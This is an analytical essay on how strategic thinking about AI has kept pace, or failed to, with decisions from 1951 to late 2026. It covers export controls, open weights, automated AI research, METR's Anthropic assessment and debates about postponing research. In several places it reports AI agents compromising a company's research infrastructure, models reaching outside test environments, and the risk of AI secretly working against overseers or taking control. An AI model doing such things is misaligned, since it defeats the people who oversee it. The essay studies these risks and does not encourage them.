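In a 1951 lecture, Turing said that thinking machines would soon outstrip people, and that "at some stage" we should expect them to take control. He did not say what people should do about this, so the lecture counts as a forecast rather than strategic analysis. Norbert Wiener, an American mathematician, went further in *Science* in 1960. He argued that a machine might pursue its goal too fast for people to interrupt, so they should make sure beforehand that it was the goal they wanted. Arthur Samuel, an IBM engineer who had taught a computer to play draughts, replied in the same journal that a machine only carries out its programmers' intentions.

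In 1965 I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing during the war, described what he called an intelligence explosion. He argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, and that its successors would be better still. Good thought the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

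The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed these arguments at book length in *Superintelligence* (2014). Elon Musk recommended the book that August, and Sam Altman recommended it early the next year. In December 2015 they helped found OpenAI, partly because they feared that Google would control advanced AI. Szilard's warnings about a German atomic bomb had similarly helped start the American bomb project.

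### Institutes, government bodies and company teams

The first standing institution can reasonably be dated to 2005, 17 years before ChatGPT, when Oxford University opened the Future of Humanity Institute with Bostrom as director. Groups at Cambridge, Berkeley and Georgetown followed between 2012 and 2019. The British government did not set up its AI Safety Institute until November 2023, a year after ChatGPT, and the United States announced its own the same month.

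The AI safety field is still small. Stephen McAleese estimated that about 400 people worked full time on AI safety in 2022 and about 1,100 in 2025, nearly half of them on governance and other non-technical questions. The British institute had more than 100 technical staff in 2025, not far below the 143 people at the Office of Technology Assessment when Congress closed it. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI models, has piloted risk assessments with five large AI companies and gives technical help to the European AI Office.

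Some of these bodies did not last. OpenAI formed a team in July 2023 to work out how to control AI more capable than people, promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then, and dissolved it in May 2024. Oxford closed the Future of Humanity Institute in April 2024.

### The release of ChatGPT

OpenAI's staff had thought hard about releasing language models before they released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. In 2019 they held back the full version of an earlier model, GPT-2, for nine months while they studied how people might misuse it. The company had already warned, in its April 2018 charter, of "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions".

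According to The New York Times, OpenAI executives decided in mid-November to release a chatbot because they worried that a rival would do so first, giving staff about two weeks to prepare it. The company called it a research preview and expected little of it, since programmers could already use similar models. Helen Toner, then an OpenAI director, later said the board learned of the release on Twitter.

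ChatGPT gained an estimated 100 million users in about two months, and Google's managers declared a "code red". OpenAI had applied its technical analysis by training the model to refuse harmful requests. Nobody seems to have asked whether a popular chatbot would start the race that the charter had warned against. OpenAI could have withdrawn the product later, but that would not have stopped its competitors.

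### Chips and model weights

American controls on chip exports are the clearest case of decision-makers using strategic analysis of AI. In December 2019 Saif Khan of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology recommended restricting the equipment that China needed to make advanced chips. A national commission gave similar advice in March 2021. That year Jason Matheny, the Georgetown centre's founding director, took a senior post at the White House, and some of his former colleagues joined the government. On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines for making them.

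The analysts were less successful at predicting how others would respond. Within weeks Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, was selling a version for China that fell just under the limits, and smugglers moved other chips through third countries. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) records that Nvidia stopped shipping AI chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia in November 2026, after the United States tightened its rules. The same month, Bloomberg reported that at least two data centres in China were running chips never approved for export there. A later president can lift the controls, but China has meanwhile invested heavily in making its own chips.

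A company that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, cannot take them back. Anyone with a copy can run the model, study it, or train it to ignore its safeguards. In 2017 Bostrom argued that openness would spread the benefits of AI in the short run but might later intensify competition and leave developers less time for safety. Meta offered its LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, and somebody leaked it within about a week. That July Meta published the weights of Llama 2 for almost anyone to use. Elizabeth Seger and colleagues did not finish one of the first detailed studies of when such releases might be too dangerous until September, two months after the Llama 2 release.

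Later releases were better prepared. Before OpenAI published the weights of two models in August 2025, its staff made a version as dangerous as they could in biology and hacking, through further training, to see what a malicious user might achieve. They concluded that it added little to what people could already do with other open models.

### AI that does AI research

In October 2025, OpenAI publicly committed to automating its own work, setting deadlines of September 2026 for an "automated research intern" and March 2028 for a full AI researcher. Most other AI companies moved toward automation more gradually, as their staff handed one task after another to AI, so October 2025 is only a rough date for the decision.

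OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration* (2026), published that September, that it had met the first deadline by its own measurements. It also admitted that it did not yet know how to get safely to full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors without people. Good had raised this problem sixty years before OpenAI set its deadlines. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had at the same time asked companies to slow down voluntarily and governments to impose safety rules.

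OpenAI has sometimes paused or restricted its own work. In July 2026 its staff discovered that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and the company paused one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks. In August it restricted work on a model called Astra, which showed signs of dangerous hacking ability. In the workloads OpenAI analysed, the computing power used for Astra-class models fell by a further 59 percent in a week, but researchers moved to other models, which offset about 85 percent of the drop. Anyone who proposes a slowdown therefore has to consider how the freed computing power will be used.

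### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI). Under the accord, companies that train and deploy the most advanced models should monitor them for dangerous abilities, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an outside auditor to check it again, and have independent directors oversee everyone involved (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up these terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The document is two pages long and creates no legal duties, though Trump called it morally binding.

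The layers resemble a scheme that banks have long used and that the governance researcher Jonas Schuett adapted for AI companies in December 2022. In response to recent disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI that models had reached outside their test environments, the drafters also asked companies to make sure that models do not break into computer systems.

The signatories agreed to work out the standards later. Reuters reported on 3 December that the companies must have safety teams and outside auditors in place by 31 December, and that minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. That is 124 days after the signing and a month after the deadline for appointing the people who are supposed to check the controls.

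| Analysis | Decision it bore on | Lead time | Uptake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiener on machines' goals, 1960 | ChatGPT, November 2022 | About 62 years | Indirect |
| OpenAI's charter on racing, April 2018 | ChatGPT, November 2022 | 4 years 7 months | Little visible |
| Khan on chipmaking equipment, December 2019 | Export controls, October 2022 | 2 years 10 months | Adopted and extended |
| Bostrom on openness, February 2017 | Llama 2, July 2023 | 6 years 5 months | None visible |
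| Seger and colleagues on open weights, September 2023 | Llama 2, July 2023 | −2 months | None possible |
| Good on self-improving machines, 1965 | OpenAI's research deadlines, October 2025 | About 60 years | Danger acknowledged, no solution |
| Schuett on layers of control, December 2022 | Accord, September 2026 | 3 years 9 months | Similar approach |
| Minimum standards, due January 2027 | Accord, September 2026 | −4 months | None possible |

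### Work that a computer can check

Unlike rockets and bombs, AI might do some of the missing analysis itself. In mathematics, it has already helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 about the prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof with Claude and released it on 20 November 2026, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof took up 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, so nobody had to read it all to verify it. Lean's community certified it as correct the next day, after several independent checks, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

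Automatic checking makes even an unreliable worker useful. Suppose an AI system finds a correct proof in only one attempt out of 1,000, and its owner runs 5,000 independent attempts:

chance of at least one correct proof = 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99 percent

The computer discards the proofs that fail. Without it, someone would have to find about five sound arguments among 5,000 that might all look plausible. Developers can also train a model by rewarding it for each proof that passes, which they could not do with essays on deterrence. If an AI system had told Truman in 1950 that the Soviet Union would honour a pledge not to test hydrogen bombs, no program could have confirmed that prediction.

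### Forecasting and strategic judgement

Forecasts are easier to check than essays because events eventually show whether they were right. In 2025 Robert de Neufville, a forecaster, wrote that the best language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. He changed his mind in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville 2026), though he now works with a company that sells AI forecasts. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI agents' results on its test, ForecastBench, were statistically indistinguishable from those of skilled human forecasters. In August AI agents held five of the top ten places, including first, in a public tournament run by the forecasting site Metaculus.

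Metaculus also compares AI systems with professional forecasters. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reported that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points a question, compared with 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. The new gap is far too small to distinguish from chance, but results varied too much between questions to show that the two teams are equal. Four of the professionals each outscored every bot. A team of all 274 bots did much worse than the team of the best ten.

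AI forecasting adds to strategic capacity. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that a team of top human forecasters used to cost thousands of dollars and take weeks, and that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are only about six months behind specialised forecasting systems. A junior official can now get a respectable forecast without requesting a budget.

Strategists, however, mostly need conditional forecasts, and Alexander lists these among the tasks that nobody yet knows whether AI can do well. Suppose a minister asks how likely war is if her government sells missiles to an ally, and how likely if it does not. The government will do only one of these, so nobody can check the forecast for the other. Even the forecast for the option it chooses is hard to score, since it would take well over a hundred similar decisions to tell a true risk of 30 percent from one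 of 20 percent. AI systems could already be very good at such questions without anybody being able to prove it.

There seem to be few public tests of how well language models analyze policy, and they age quickly. In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five language models play the leaders of imaginary countries, and all five escalated conflicts in ways that were hard to predict. Those models are long out of date, and the experiment did not test whether they could give a government good advice.

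Conceptual arguments are even harder to test. Someone has to judge whether an argument such as Schelling's about surprise attack is right, and if the judges are human experts, the test measures agreement with experts. An AI system might lose marks for a correct argument that the experts wrongly rejected.

Research companies have weaker evidence from their own work. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude can match or beat skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment but is much worse at choosing goals. *rTaste* (2026), a study of how AI agents choose research questions, cites findings that agents are poor at judging whether they have enough evidence and are overconfident about their own success on coding tasks. Strategic thinking consists largely of choosing which questions matter and deciding when the evidence is sufficient.

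### How much of AI research AI can do

OpenAI has published the most detailed figures on its own staff. By mid-August 2026 AI agents in its research organisation were running for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a person worked. That measures activity, not usefulness. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), which came out on 18 November, the company estimated how often agents finish a task without help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the results:

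| Task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Would take a person 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The success rate also varied by type of work, from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing the code that serves models to users. In August, very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reported that OpenAI maintains people are still central to the work, although some researchers' agents were costing $23,000 a day.

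Those figures cannot show whether the agents have good ideas. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tried to measure this separately from programming skill. They gave each AI model a research problem and let it propose experiments, which a second AI system, the same one every time, carried out. They recruited 24 human experts to do the same job under the same conditions, and compared the models with the best expert on each of the eight problems. If the expert needed 40 hours of computing to reach a given score and the model needed 20, the model was twice as efficient.

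The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts (plausible range 1.15 to 4.37). Efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025, and every 14 months before that. An average attempt cost $282 for Opus 5.5 and $9,123 for an expert. The quality of the models' final results improved more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months over the whole period.

Jaffe and Sherburn had chosen problems with quick, clear scores. When they hid the scoring method on four of them, the efficiency of two other models fell by roughly half, though with so few problems this could be chance. The models were also worse than the best experts at telling a real improvement from luck, because they rarely ran an experiment twice. The researchers found no truly new component in 540 of the models' solutions, but they found none in the human experts' solutions either, so this is weak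 evidence that people have an advantage. They did not test whether a model can choose a problem worth solving.

From August to October 2026, METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing researchers and studying internal data, to find out how much all this was speeding up a whole company. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the rate on Anthropic's main index of ability was 1.9 times the earlier one, but that other reasonable analyses gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration.

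Faster AI progress leaves analysts less time to study a future ability before a company builds it. If progress doubled in speed, an expected four years would become two.

### What outside analysts cannot see

Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the report, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions, state that there were redactions, and say which findings depended on the redacted material. It added that much of the redacted evidence was open to several interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it.

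Anthropic's reason is respectable, and Szilard asked physicists for the same kind of silence in 1939. But readers have to take the most important part of the assessment on trust. They cannot check whether METR weighed the evidence well or look for an explanation it missed.

The public may also be looking at the wrong models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that anyone who studied only released models could argue that progress had jumped once and otherwise kept its old pace. The steady acceleration appears only when the models Anthropic uses internally are included. The AI safety group Redwood Research likewise had to guess what Anthropic meant when it suggested that a model had made its staff four times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* describes the most straightforward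 meaning as very unlikely to be true.

METR's access changed the public record. In May 2026 METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research. In August Anthropic told the public that AI had made its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version was less definite, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). In it, Anthropic estimated a factor just under two and considered this more likely too high than too low, but still thought a factor above two was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report.

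The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatic acceleration. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models of July 2026 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR published, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, because of what it expected from future models. Nobody outside Anthropic could have questioned the August figure if an outside reviewer had not been given access to the company.

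The outsider, METR, had a team equal to about two and a half full-time people, and the whole assessment took about 28 person-weeks. RAND's analysts had also waited for secret data on the hydrogen bomb, but they worked for the government that was making the decisions and could brief it on everything they found.

### The best-analysed technology, or one that outran its analysts?

People who think AI is better prepared for than any earlier technology can point to more than sixty years of serious warnings and to standing institutions that existed 17 years before ChatGPT. In 1928, 17 years before the first atomic bomb, no physicist had a budget to study such weapons. The founders of the leading AI companies had read the warnings, and several of those companies have stated in advance which AI abilities would make them add safeguards or stop. An outside evaluator studied one company's internal data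 while the acceleration was still under way, and the chip controls followed advice that a specialised institute had published nearly three years earlier.

The opposing view is that most of this early work was too general to use. Wiener and Good gave reasons to worry about a machine's goals, but no help to an executive deciding whether to release a chatbot in two weeks. Bostrom wrote a much longer book, but it predated the language models that companies now sell, and he said little in it about products that millions of people would use long before machines surpassed humans. Studies of more specific questions often came late, as with Llama 2, or have yet to appear, as with the standards under the accord.

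The second view fits the companies' decisions better. Analysts had an obvious effect when they worked out a specific policy and then joined the government, as with chip exports. Where a company could act alone and feared a rival, it usually acted first. The long history of warnings explains why companies had safety teams and thresholds at all. But it also helped persuade some of the founders to build the technology before somebody less careful did, and those founders now run companies that are racing each other.

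## The case for leaving AI questions to later thinkers, and the replies

The AI safety field is far too small to study every decision that AI may force on governments and companies. Some researchers therefore want to leave many questions until AI systems can do most of the thinking. Their critics mostly agree that later thinkers will be better equipped, but doubt that they will reliably reach answers before the decisions have to be made.

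### Ord on early and late work

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord asked when people should work to reduce threats that could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its future. His main reason for waiting is that people see distant dangers poorly. A researcher who spends ten years trying to make self-improving AI safe may then learn that another danger mattered more, or that ordinary AI researchers would have solved her problem anyway. Ord thought it quite plausible that research on a specific danger was worth less than a tenth as much in 2014 as it would be later, partly because later researchers would have better tools.

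Other work is worth more the earlier people do it. If a field is heading in the wrong direction, changing its course sooner saves more effort. Someone who takes a degree at 25 can use it for longer than someone who takes it at 45. Recruitment can also compound, and Ord guessed that an hour spent building a movement early might well produce a hundred hours of work later.

Ord also considered what he called serial depth, the number of steps people have to finish one after another. Even a large crew must finish the first storey of a skyscraper before starting on the second. Deep research may have the same structure, though Ord was less certain of this than of his other points.

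He concluded that people should spend the next decade mostly on direction, skills and growth, and leave most research on specific dangers until later. He made exceptions for research that would attract other scientists or show whether a danger was real. Experts at the time gave a 50 percent chance of roughly human-level AI by about 2040 or 2050, so he expected to have 25 to 35 years.

The value of growth depends heavily on that figure. At 20 percent a year, one hour of work grows to a hundred in about 25 years. OpenAI released ChatGPT a little over eight years after Ord's essay, by which time the hour would have grown to between four and five. Some of the growth he hoped for happened. In *Broad Timelines* (2026), Ord recalls that he did not know what the researcher Allan Dafoe meant by "AI governance" when they met ten years earlier. Hundreds of people now work in that field.

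### Which questions Forethought would postpone

*Which questions can't we punt*, a 2026 essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, applies similar reasoning to AI strategy. Owen Cotton-Barratt, Rose Hadshar and a co-author argue that there are more open questions than people can study now, and that AI will eventually provide far more capacity to study them. Work done today could then be worth a hundredth of what it seems, unless it helps with a decision that comes before AI can help or makes that help arrive sooner.

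They concentrate on an early period that ends a month or two after the world's capacity for strategic research has grown a hundredfold. They guess that this is about five years away, with a range of perhaps 1.5 to 15 years. Growing a hundredfold in 15 years requires growth of 36 percent a year, while doing so in 18 months requires capacity to multiply more than twentyfold each year.

Many of the questions they would postpone concern superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at nearly everything.

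| Area | Leave until later | Work on now |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Legal systems for living alongside superintelligent AI | Rules for weaker AI that could lead on to the next system |
| Alignment (making AI pursue the goals people intend) | Controlling a superintelligence that appears in a world otherwise like today's | Making early systems safe enough to trust with harder problems |
| Coups | Stopping coups that only much stronger AI would make possible | Nearer-term coups and the precedents people set now |
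| Space | How to divide up the galaxies | Useful concepts and a rough idea of what may happen |
| AI welfare | How companies should respond to what models report about themselves | When AI might deserve moral concern, and which choices will be hard to undo |

For late-stage issues, they would assume that a question can wait until somebody gives a reason it can't. They would still spend a little time on a quick first answer, partly in case they are wrong about what can wait. They also want people to keep working on basic concepts. AI might learn to do research within existing concepts before it can invent better ones, so human work on concepts might stay useful for longer. A little early work also helps because people who have tried to answer a question themselves are better at judging an AI system's answer.

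The three researchers accept that the same argument will apply again later. Even when AI is advancing very fast, waiting a bit longer will bring more and better thinking, so people will always have a reason to postpone whatever they can. The plan therefore depends on somebody noticing that a decision is close. Past decisions often came with little warning. Kennedy committed the United States to a moon landing 43 days after Gagarin's flight, and OpenAI's staff had about two weeks to prepare ChatGPT.

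### How much value early work keeps

Ord replied to the essay in its comments. He agreed that work would lose most of its value if a hundred times as much was certain to follow before anyone needed it, but he did not think anyone could be certain. Call the chance of this *p*. If the later work does not come, today's work keeps its full value, and if it does come, today's work keeps less than 1 percent. On average:

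value of today's work ≈ (1 − *p*) × its value if no later help comes

When *p* is 50 percent, the value falls by about half. That may not change what an individual should do, because one topic is often more than twice as good a use of her time as another. At 90 percent the value falls to about a tenth, and many more people should switch topics. Ord concluded that timing is an important factor in choosing what to work on but should not rule topics out.

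He also considered how a whole field should divide its effort. Suppose the benefits of research are logarithmic, so that each doubling of effort on a topic adds the same amount. One more year of work then adds an amount inversely proportional to the years people have already spent. If a field spends *x* years on one topic and *y* on another of equal importance, with chances *p*₁ and *p*₂ that later work will replace its own:

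total value = (1 − *p*₁) × ln *x* + (1 − *p*₂) × ln *y*

value of one more year on the first topic = (1 − *p*₁) ÷ *x*

value of one more year on the second topic = (1 − *p*₂) ÷ *y*

If one of these were larger than the other, the field could do better by moving a year of work to that topic. The best division is therefore the one that makes them equal:

*x* ÷ *y* = (1 − *p*₁) ÷ (1 − *p*₂)

Effort should be proportional to 1 − *p*. Suppose a field has 110 researcher-years to divide between an urgent topic, where *p* is zero, and a distant one, where *p* is 0.9. The values of 1 − *p* are 1 and 0.1, so the urgent topic gets 100 years and the distant one gets 10. One more year would then be worth the same on either topic, because 1 ÷ 100 equals 0.1 ÷ 10.

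| Chance that later work replaces today's | Value that today's work keeps | Effort for every 100 years on a topic that cannot wait |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100 years |
| 50% | 50% | 50 years |
| 90% | 10% | 10 years |
| 99% | 1% | 1 year |

Ten years out of 110 is more than the minimal effort the essay suggests. Ord thought the case for more work was especially good for topics that seemed more important than others. If the distant topic were ten times as important, the field should divide its time equally.

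The formula counts everyone's work on a topic. If other people had already spent ten years on the distant topic, a new team with 100 years of work to allocate should spend all of it on the urgent one. Ord's assumption of logarithmic returns, taken literally, also makes the first hour of work on any topic infinitely valuable, so the formula can never recommend that everyone ignore a topic. This result follows from the assumption and is not evidence about AI.

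Ord himself noted that he had also simplified by assuming later help would be either overwhelming or negligible. It could plausibly fall in between. If later researchers did only three times as much work as today's researchers, an extra hour of work today would keep a quarter of its value instead of about 1 percent.

### Planning for a world without AI help

Cotton-Barratt agreed with the mathematics but not with how Ord used it. Early work on a distant topic matters only if AI help fails to come, so he thought researchers should plan specifically for that situation instead of discounting work they would have done anyway. For example, someone who wants to help governments decide who owns asteroid minerals might write a long treatise. But if AI help never arrives, officials may have to decide in a hurry with few advisers, and a short draft treaty might be more useful to them.

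Cotton-Barratt also asked where an hour of work would make the most difference. He expected a world without timely AI help to go significantly worse than a world with it. Researchers might have more influence in the world without it, because fewer people would be thinking about the problem, or less, because nobody would have time to listen. They might instead do more good by making the help more likely to arrive. He was unsure which of these was true, but he thought the answer mattered more than the size of the discount.

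They disagreed most about how high *p* can be. Ord thought it would be hard to justify a figure above 90 percent. Cotton-Barratt expected very rapid progress in many areas, with some tasks far harder than others. He did not assume that people would do something useful as soon as it became possible, but he thought a figure above 90 percent was reasonable if it became very easy long before anyone needed it. He gave the moon landing as an analogy. He thought tools for strategic thinking were such an obvious idea that somebody would probably build them before AI's most radical effects. He would not bet everything on this, but he wanted part of the field to plan on that basis.

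Raising one's confidence from 90 to 99 percent reduces the recommended effort on a topic from ten years to one. Ninety-nine percent seems defensible for a question like how to divide up the galaxies, which people probably will not have to settle for a long time. That much confidence seems hard to justify for a question that a company might settle in the next five years.

### What could keep the help from arriving

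Ord accepted that planning for a world without AI help was technically the right approach, though he was unsure how much it would change. He gave several reasons to doubt that the help would come in time. Researchers outside the leading companies may lack access to the best tools. People may need the analysis earlier than they expect, because new ideas take time to spread. And AI may become very good at engineering well before it becomes good at conceptual and philosophical work.

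A simple calculation shows how confident someone has to be to reject all these doubts. If three independent obstacles could each prevent the help, and the chance of avoiding all of them is to be 90 percent, each obstacle can have a chance of only about 3.4 percent:

(1 − 0.034)³ ≈ 0.90

If the obstacles tend to occur together, each can be somewhat likelier, but the three would still have to be improbable.

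Evidence already supports each of these doubts. Outside researchers cannot use Anthropic's unreleased models or see what the company removed from METR's assessment. Ideas have also spread slowly in the past, as RAND's did before reaching American war plans.

The evidence on AI's abilities is more mixed. *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (Africa, March 2026) argued that AI was rapidly taking over the technical part of alignment research but could not yet replace human judgement about which questions matter, and was unlikely to within 18 months. Claude Opus 5.5 has since chosen experiments better than experts, but only on problems that people had picked.

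### Preparations that thinking cannot speed up

The essay's argument applies best to questions that people can answer by thinking alone. Much preparation also needs equipment, trained staff, public support or a change in the law. Suppose a network of laboratories to detect new diseases would take one year to design and four years to build. If AI did the design work a hundred times faster, the project would still take four years and about four days. A government that waited three years for that AI would finish about two years later than one that started at once.

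Ord makes a similar calculation for slow projects in *Broad Timelines*. A book takes about five years to plan, write, publish and find enough readers to have much effect. In March 2026 he put the chance of transformative AI within five years at one in five. By this he meant AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong, and that was already doubling the rate of scientific progress. On that estimate a book keeps about 80 percent of its expected value, so he thinks people may be too quick to rule out projects like writing a book, founding an organisation or training students. If recent acceleration raised the chance to one in two, the book would keep half its value, which might still make it worthwhile for someone who writes good books.

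Ord thinks it would be a mistake to wait until the date becomes clear, because it probably won't become clear until events have already begun. By then most careful responses would take too long, and governments would have only the crudest ones left.

### Decisions that come before superintelligence

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) criticise a bolder case for waiting. Some people think alignment is the only problem worth preparing for, because a misaligned superintelligence would take control and an aligned one could solve everything else. MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that many things can wait. For example, there is little point in searching for new drugs by hand if AI will soon do it much faster.

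But some problems may arise before superintelligence. A small group could use moderately capable AI to take over a country or an AI company. If the group then controlled the first superintelligence, nobody else could ask it to restore the balance of power. MacAskill and Moorhouse also think people can agree to share power, or reform slow institutions, only if they start before AI starts improving rapidly.

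This fits the history of the Outer Space Treaty, which the superpowers signed before either knew who would reach the moon first. It is also a reason to start some of the work that the Forethought essay would postpone. MacAskill and Moorhouse want people to begin designing institutions now for property in space and the rights of digital beings. But an early agreement may leave the hardest questions open, as the treaty did with lunar minerals.

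People can also try to delay the decision. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest an agreement not to send settlement probes beyond the solar system for now, which would give everyone more time to think with AI's help. Biologists paused some experiments in 1974, but the pause was brief and narrow, so it is limited evidence that rival governments would hold back for longer.

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI that can replace human researchers to produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years. They illustrate this by imagining the events after 1925 happening ten times as fast. The Manhattan Project would have lasted about three months, and the Cuban missile crisis 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, thought his brother's advisers would have chosen a much riskier course with only 24 hours to decide.

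If technology advanced much faster, human institutions would probably not keep up. In 2020 the US Food and Drug Administration held a key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine almost a month after the companies announced their trial results, possibly because the agency has to announce such meetings at least 15 days in advance. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare rapid progress to a world in which technology changes at its usual pace but people are awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

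### Making AI better at strategy

If the best thinking may come too late, people could try to produce it sooner. *Increasing AI Strategic Competence as a Safety Approach*, a post by the computer engineer Wei Dai, proposes making AI systems better at strategy. A system that understood its situation well enough might conclude that building much more capable successors was too dangerous, and help people organise a pause. Dai had hoped to make AI better at philosophy, but he came to think this might be too hard. Both subjects provide little feedback, but he thinks strategy has a clearer goal and is closer to skills that developers can already train, such as smaller-scale planning.

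Other writers have suggested that AI systems should refuse to do dangerous research. Dai doubts this would work, because a company could retrain a system that refused. He would rather have AI advise and persuade people but leave the decision to them.

Dai warns that the plan could backfire, because if the systems' goals are wrong, better strategy would help them take control. One reader of his post pointed out that many people already think it is a bad idea to build superintelligence now, and lack only the power to get everyone else to stop. Another feared that developers would train AI to play down the risks of its own improvement. A company could do this unintentionally if its staff gave lower marks to answers that warned them to stop.

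The objection about power seems the most serious for a plan that depends on persuasion. Bohr and Franck also had good arguments, but they could not get governments to negotiate before using the bomb. AI might do better, because it could advise every government at once and suggest terms that each side would accept.

### Tools for human strategists

Developers could instead build tools that help people think, without giving an AI system goals of its own. Forethought's *Design sketches* (2026) describes three. The first would answer questions about the future as easily as a search engine answers questions about the present. It would break a vague question, such as how good British AI will be in two years, into several precise ones, estimate the probability of each possible answer and explain the results.

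The second tool would simulate what might happen after a decision. AI systems would play the governments and companies involved, and another system would judge the effects of their moves. After hundreds of runs, the tool would report which outcomes were common and which choices changed the result. The third would use public records to help readers work out why a politician or company acted as it did, which now takes journalists and analysts a lot of time.

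Forethought thinks basic versions of all three are already possible, but the forecasting tool is the easiest to improve because its answers can eventually be checked against events. Nobody can check a scenario about 2030 until 2030, and a bias in the system that judges the moves would distort every run. Testing the tools on the past would partly solve this. Researchers could train a model only on texts from before August 1945, ask it when the Soviet Union would test an atomic bomb, and compare its answer with Groves's 20 years and Franck's three or four. They would have to make sure no later text had slipped into the training data.

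The tools could also do harm. People might trust them too much, especially on unusual questions where past cases are a poor guide. Someone planning a fraud or a coup could use them as easily as an honest official. If the answers kept improving as users spent more on computing, rich organisations could use their better foresight to outmanoeuvre everyone else. Forethought expects the tools to do more good than harm if many people can use them, but says this judgement is worth revisiting.

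### When the technology supplies the reasoning

Unlike the earlier technologies, an AI system might analyse the consequences of releasing it or a more powerful successor. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the world's research effort grows by less than 5 percent a year. Even at 5 percent, a hundredfold increase would take 94 years, so only something like AI could achieve that in five years.

Capable AI advisers could help most where the knowledge existed but nobody had used it, as with orbital debris. In 1957, an official with such an adviser could have asked what would happen if countries kept leaving old rockets in orbit, and had an estimate the same afternoon. If analysis takes almost no time or effort, people can study hundreds of questions that seem unlikely to matter, including the few that turn out to be important.

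Faster thinking would help less where people were waiting for facts. RAND's study of the hydrogen bomb, for example, had to wait until somebody had a promising design. Faster thinking could have shortened the few months of analysis that followed, but not the wait for the design.

AI's advice is also useful only if people have good reason to trust it. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* considers handing AI systems nearly all the work of managing AI risk, including strategic decisions. It argues that this would go well only if the systems were not secretly working against the people relying on them, and that it is safest to use systems only slightly more capable than the job requires. It is hard to check whether a system is secretly working against people, because if it recommended continuing, its argument might look just as good as an honest system's.

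MacAskill and Moorhouse also worry about the opposite mistake. Once people know that AI can argue convincingly for anything, they may distrust all its arguments and ignore good advice. A future minister could dismiss a report as good as Franck's on the grounds that an AI wrote it.

Access could be as unequal as it was in 1945. A reader of *The first type of transformative AI*, an essay that shares some authors with the one on postponing questions, worried that an authoritarian government might be the first to get superior strategic advice and use it to take power permanently. The public might never learn that the technology existed. Even without such a plot, the companies that build the best models can consult them while deciding whether to release them, months before outside critics can.

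AI may also bring the decisions forward as much as it speeds up the thinking. In an invented example, a study takes two years, and officials then need six months to read it, argue about it and consult the public. If the decision is three years away, they finish six months early. The table shows what happens if AI makes both the study and the technology's development ten times faster but officials still need six months.

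| | Before AI | With study and technology ten times faster |
|---|---|---|
| Study | 24 months | 2.4 months |
| Officials read, argue and consult | 6 months | 6 months |
| Advice ready after | 30 months | 8.4 months |
| Decision due after | 36 months | 3.6 months |
| Result | 6 months early | 4.8 months late |

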